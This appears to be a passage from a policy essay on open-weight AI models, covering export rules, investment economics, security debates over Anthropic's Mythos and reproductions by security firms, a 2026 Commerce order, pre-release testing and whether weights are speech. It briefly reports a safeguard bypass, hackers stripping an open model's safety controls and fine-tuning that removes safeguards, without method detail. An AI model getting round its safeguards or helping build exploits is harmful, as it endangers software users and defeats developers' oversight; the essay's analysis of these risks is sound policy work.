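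The administration instead acted on computing power, and in mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Officials were also discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against the Chinese developers (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The House committees' report of 20 November made recommendations, starting with an American alternative to the Chinese models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access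 to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

The chip rule complicates Thierer's claim that Washington cannot set AI policy for the world. He was probably right that licensing American developers would not stop foreign ones. But Moonshot expects longer gaps between releases, which suggests that controls on computing power could at least slow foreign developers down.

### Ball's objection

Ball responded to K3 in a post on X on 17 July, which onusoz (2026) copied in full. By then he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because, he argued, they deter capital spending on AI. He was surprised that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were so keen on open models, and suspected they liked them because governments cannot effectively control them.

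Lambert, unlike Ball, explained how the deterrence works. A strong free model limits what closed developers can charge, leaving them less profit to put into the next model. Investors also give them less money because they expect the companies to be worth less in the long run.

A hypothetical example shows why the size of the gap matters. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and sells for twelve months before a better one replaces it. After running costs, it earns $500 million a month while it is ahead of every free model, but only $50 million a month once a free model catches up.

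| Invented example | Nine-month lead | Four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings while ahead | $4.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Earnings afterwards | $0.15 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Cost of training | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Result | $1.65 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |

The developer breaks even if its lead lasts about five months and ten days. An investor who expected a shorter lead would not pay for the run.

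The answer depends on the $50 million figure, though. With a four-month lead, the developer would still break even if it kept earning $125 million a month after a free model caught up, perhaps because customers valued its reliability or found switching too much trouble. A closed rival that caught up in four months would also hurt its earnings, so part of Ball's objection applies to any competition. Neither Ball nor Lambert gave figures for how much investment open weights had deterred.

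Ball then argued that a world dominated by open weights would probably end in "full AI communism". He reasoned that if companies cannot profit from building models, the state has to provide them as a public good, which he said China proposes. He called this future "a dystopian hellscape". As evidence that it could happen, he recalled that many supposed accelerationists had lobbied him, while he was in government, for a federally funded data centre costing at least $10 billion. Start-ups would have used it to train models at a subsidy and then given them away.

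He did not want to ban open weights, and called talk of a ban one of the "dumber motifs" of AI policy. He said he might accept open release at K3's level of marginal risk, although he expected later models to be noticeably more dangerous. But he predicted that the administration would see an advantage in creating "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. Agencies could warn of possible backdoors, even without good justification, until banks and other regulated companies stopped using the models. Chilson and Whitehair, by contrast, wanted government to act against demonstrated harms.

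Ball's employer, OpenAI, would gain from weaker competition from free models. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but the soundness of his argument does not depend on who makes it, and OpenAI signed the open letter a week later.

### Replies to Ball

Kristian Stout, a market liberal at the International Center for Law and Economics, answered Ball in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), arguing that "a commodity is not communism". Private companies and volunteers supply open-source software, which economists call a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of Windows, yet companies built Android and much of cloud computing on it. Profits moved to other products, and Chilson and Whitehair predicted in 2024 that the same would happen with AI.

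This is a good answer to the claim that the state must take over. Companies that sell chips or hosting have reason to pay for free models, because cheap models bring them customers. It is less convincing about the pace of investment. Many contributors built Linux in small pieces over decades, whereas a frontier model requires a very large sum before anyone can use it. Chilson and Whitehair welcomed models becoming a commodity, but did not explain who would then pay for the next model.

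Stout also presented Ball with a dilemma. If customers still pay extra for the best models, free ones are little threat; if they don't, customers have decided that the extra quality isn't worth the price. This leaves out the case where customers would value a better model, but developers don't build it because a free competitor would arrive before they had recovered the cost. Governments grant patents to deal with the same problem in other industries.

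Stout thought the strongest argument against Chinese open weights was that they were a form of dumping, or selling abroad below cost to damage a rival industry. Even this seemed weak to him, since a company that gives its model away can hardly raise the price later. Moonshot published K3's licence four days after he wrote, and its terms for large hosts show one way to charge for a model with public weights. The House committees saw such licences as the start of a shift from winning users to making money from them. Stout's criticism of Ball's "regulatory risk" holds up better. He objected that it would protect American companies without anyone having to prove underpricing or injury.

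Lambert, whose newsletter business signed the open letter, agreed with Ball's claim about investment. He thought open weights would somewhat slow progress on the most advanced AI, but that OpenAI and Anthropic would still be among the most valuable companies. He considered the overall effect good for society because cheaper models would spread AI through the economy, businesses could adapt them to specialised work, and no small group of laboratories would hold so much power. He also thought slower progress would leave more time to deal with new dangers.

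Ball and Lambert therefore disagreed less about the economics than about whether the fastest possible progress is desirable. Chilson and Whitehair had promised both more innovation in the models themselves and wider use of them. In his reply, Lambert was willing to accept somewhat less innovation in the models in exchange for wider use. But he still wanted the best closed models to stay several months ahead of open ones, because he thought an open-weight model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks.

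## Whether restrictions would improve security, and whether they would be lawful

Lambert's worry about an open-weight model alone at the frontier concerns security. The think-tank writers make two claims about security, either of which could be true without the other. Thierer argued in 2024 that outsiders find and fix the flaws in open systems. R Street argued in 2026 that withholding a powerful model does not contain its abilities, because other people soon get similar results with models they already have.

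### Reading code and reading weights

Thierer wrote that open systems "help us find vulnerabilities and quickly address them", and that regulation could interrupt this process of trial and error. Chilson and Whitehair argued that fear of open models contradicted decades of experience with open-source software, citing a 2024 review that found open-source code in 96 per cent of 1,607 codebases.

Anyone who finds a faulty line in open-source software can propose a correction, but a model's weights contain no such line to correct. James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* that people who download weights still can't see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does. He called this kind of release "open distribution". Researchers can still run experiments on the weights that a closed developer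 might not allow, such as measuring how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards. These experiments can reveal a fault, but repairing it takes much more work.

Releasing a safer version of an open-weight model is also less effective than patching ordinary software. Old copies of both stay in circulation, but people running flawed software are usually the ones at risk and so have a reason to install the fix, while someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to switch to a safer version. Even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, and standard tests often miss the change, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

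A better security argument is that defenders need open models as tools. Stout pointed out that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas a free local model might check them for phishing and suspicious activity. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* noted that the guardrails on closed models can also prevent a defender from finding and patching holes in other people's systems. This argument holds only if broad access helps defenders more than attackers, though it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the weights.

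### Whether the capabilities of Mythos spread

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and build attacks that exploited them. Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organisations, including the members of a partnership called Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start.

In July, R Street's *Model Panic* argued that the capability had spread beyond this perimeter within weeks. It said that two security firms, Vidoc and AISLE, had achieved comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models, but the firms' accounts don't fully support this.

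In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security tested only closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five cases that Anthropic had made public. Vidoc gave each model the file to examine, and the model divided it into parts and checked them. Both models succeeded on two cases in every run, Claude alone succeeded on a third, and neither fully identified the flaw in the other two. Vidoc did not try to reproduce the attack that Mythos had built on the best-known flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system.

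AISLE did use mostly open-weight models, some of them Chinese, but gave them more help. Fort explained in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the firm isolated the relevant code, supplied some context and asked the models whether the code was secure. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, but only one worked out a subtler flaw in full. Fort wrote plainly that the tests did not measure whether the models could search a whole codebase unaided. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* pointed out that many sceptics nevertheless cited the tests as evidence that Mythos's capabilities were greatly overstated.

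After a reader raised an objection, AISLE also gave six models the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the models reported a flaw that was no longer there. At that rate, a model checking 1,000 pieces of code without flaws would raise about 667 false alarms. Corrected code is probably harder to judge than most because it closely resembles the faulty version, but the result shows how much AISLE had helped the models by choosing which code they examined.

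AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, supports R Street better. In it, small models scanned entire codebases rather than hand-picked extracts. They detected the FreeBSD flaw again, and the firm also reported new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Detecting flaws still shows less than building a working attack, where Fort thought Mythos was ahead. Both firms sell security systems built around AI models, so they benefit if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

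Other evaluations had mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, according to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). GPT-5.5 was generally available, but OpenAI reserved versions with fewer guardrails for vetted defenders, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. A second company with such a model is much less of a problem than an open-weight file anyone can copy, because the company can monitor its users. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* found that, on one class of flaw, Mythos caught 13.9 per cent of cases and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash, at seventeen cents a run, caught 6.7 per cent. The closed Claude Opus 5 caught 38.2 per cent.

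The September finding about Z.AI's newest open-weight model, which the House committees cited, is stronger evidence for R Street. It suggests that Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks spread to open models, but only after about five months. That delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing software, because each fix keeps protecting every system that installs it. R Street is right that withholding a model cannot contain a capability permanently, but a temporary restriction may still be worthwhile.

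### The order of June 2026

R Street's other example was a federal order of 12 June 2026, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even an employee in the United States. The order came after someone reported a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

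Two weeks later, Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

R Street said the shutdown had helped Chinese developers and shown foreign customers that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, at about a fifth of the price of leading American models. Z.AI's founder publicly lamented the restriction. R Street gave no figures for downloads or use before and after the order. American companies were already turning to Chinese models because the models were cheap, so the order's own effect is unknown.

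The kill-switch argument is more convincing. A business with its own copy of an open-weight model can't lose it overnight, as it could a closed model. But the same fact worries critics of open release. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model with a dangerous fault, neither Commerce nor Anthropic could have withdrawn it.

### Testing before release

The critics first argue that safeguards and monitoring are lost once weights are public. R Street itself reported that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to strip its safety controls. The harm they can cause depends on what the model can do without those controls, so the danger grows as models improve.

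In July 2026, Anthropic, which some people had accused of wanting a ban, said it had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It added that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, because the rule probably wouldn't apply to them. It wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend.

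Anthropic disagreed with the claim in July's open letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example was biology, where it feared that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defending a population takes years. If so, a five-month delay would help far less against a disease than against software flaws. A useful restriction would have to last longer and apply to foreign developers too. Anthropic accepted that testing would need to be global and include China, and thought limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible.

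The same tests would affect open-weight models more than closed ones. If a closed model fails, its developer can still offer it with tighter controls, but the developer of an open-weight model may have to keep the weights private unless research produces safeguards that survive modification. A law that made release depend on passing would be licensing, which the think-tank writers oppose. Anthropic did not say what should follow a failed test. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* called Anthropic's position ambiguous, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from weaker open competition, although it said that protecting its business was not its goal.

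Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a tiered system in which a developer would release weights only if it had credible evidence that it could manage the risks. This reverses the burden of proof in NTIA's report, under which the government would need significant evidence before restricting anything. They acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but argued that waiting for it could be a serious mistake. Their proposal has the same problem Ball saw in the first version of SB 1047, which is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use. Tests for a short list of grave harms would be more practical.

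Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral on open weights, made a case for waiting to restrict them. It expected smaller attacks to come before catastrophic ones and to provoke a strong government response. It conceded that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no smaller attack to serve as a warning. A ban imposed after an attack would also leave the attacker's model in circulation.

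Ball's response to Kimi K3 showed that he expects the risk of open release to grow, and Lambert agrees. Lambert guessed in Interconnects that publishing Mythos's weights in July would have done relatively minor harm, but warned that far stronger models were coming. He still opposed heavy regulation because he thought open models would eventually cross every dangerous threshold regardless of the law, and that restrictions might make people complacent about their defences. He wanted government to build up its ability to test models instead.

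### Whether weights are speech

A restriction that improved security would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Chilson and Whitehair based their argument on *Bernstein v. US Department of State* (1996). Export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, to get official permission to publish an encryption program, and the State Department refused. A federal trial court held that source code, the text a programmer writes, is speech. It said the same of object code, the machine-readable version, which it compared to a player piano roll.

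Chilson and Whitehair argued that weights are like object code because they communicate information to a computer. They noted that recipes and instruction manuals are also functional and are still speech. They also argued that courts should apply strict scrutiny to rules requiring a developer to train a model to answer in ways the government prefers, because such rules would be content-based. Strict scrutiny requires the government to have a compelling reason and to draw the restriction narrowly.

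*Bernstein* is weaker support than their filing suggests. As Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with Bernstein about source code but expressly declined to rule on object code. It then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended before it ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the First Amendment to a program that decoded copy-protected DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing the program because the order targeted its function and affected speech only incidentally. A court could therefore accept that weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on distributing them.

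Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights usually fall outside the First Amendment. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but even a skilled engineer cannot read meaning from the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argued that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights as a protest or when a restriction stops people from using models at all. His argument seems right for a company that publishes weights so that customers can run them, but less convincing for a laboratory that publishes them so that other scientists can study them.

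The Third Circuit gave his side some support in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns, the court held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". It upheld the dismissal of the case because the publisher had not given enough facts to show whether its files qualified for protection. Under this test, a developer would need evidence that people use its weights to exchange ideas. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

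Some supporters of regulation also see a constitutional problem with restricting open release. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) proposed a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI and thought the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. But they still classed restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a limit that stops speech before it happens and that courts rarely permit.

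In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Bartholdi (2026) argued that people have a right to receive what a model writes and that a developer's choice of guardrails is a form of editing. Salib argued that there is no protected speech without a protected speaker, but that rules on tools that help people speak still receive some scrutiny. If Bartholdi is right, the protection applies equally to open and closed models.

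No court has decided whether model weights are speech, or how strictly to judge a law against publishing them.

### What export and sanctions powers can reach

Commerce based the June order on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown considered both uses novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

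Whether or not the order was lawful, it worked because Anthropic could switch the models off, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights. Stout explained that export rules generally do not cover freely published software, and that putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading its model. Requiring an American developer to get an export licence before publishing weights would revive the dispute in *Bernstein*.

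According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, officials also considered the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The act exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A free model file might also qualify, but no court has ruled on this.

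Stout thought restrictions on services and transactions had the best chance of surviving in court. For example, the government can refuse to buy products that use Chinese models, or regulate the companies that host those models. Such rules could affect most American use of a model as large as K3, which few people can run without a host. They would have little effect on smaller models that people run on their own computers, or on an attacker abroad.
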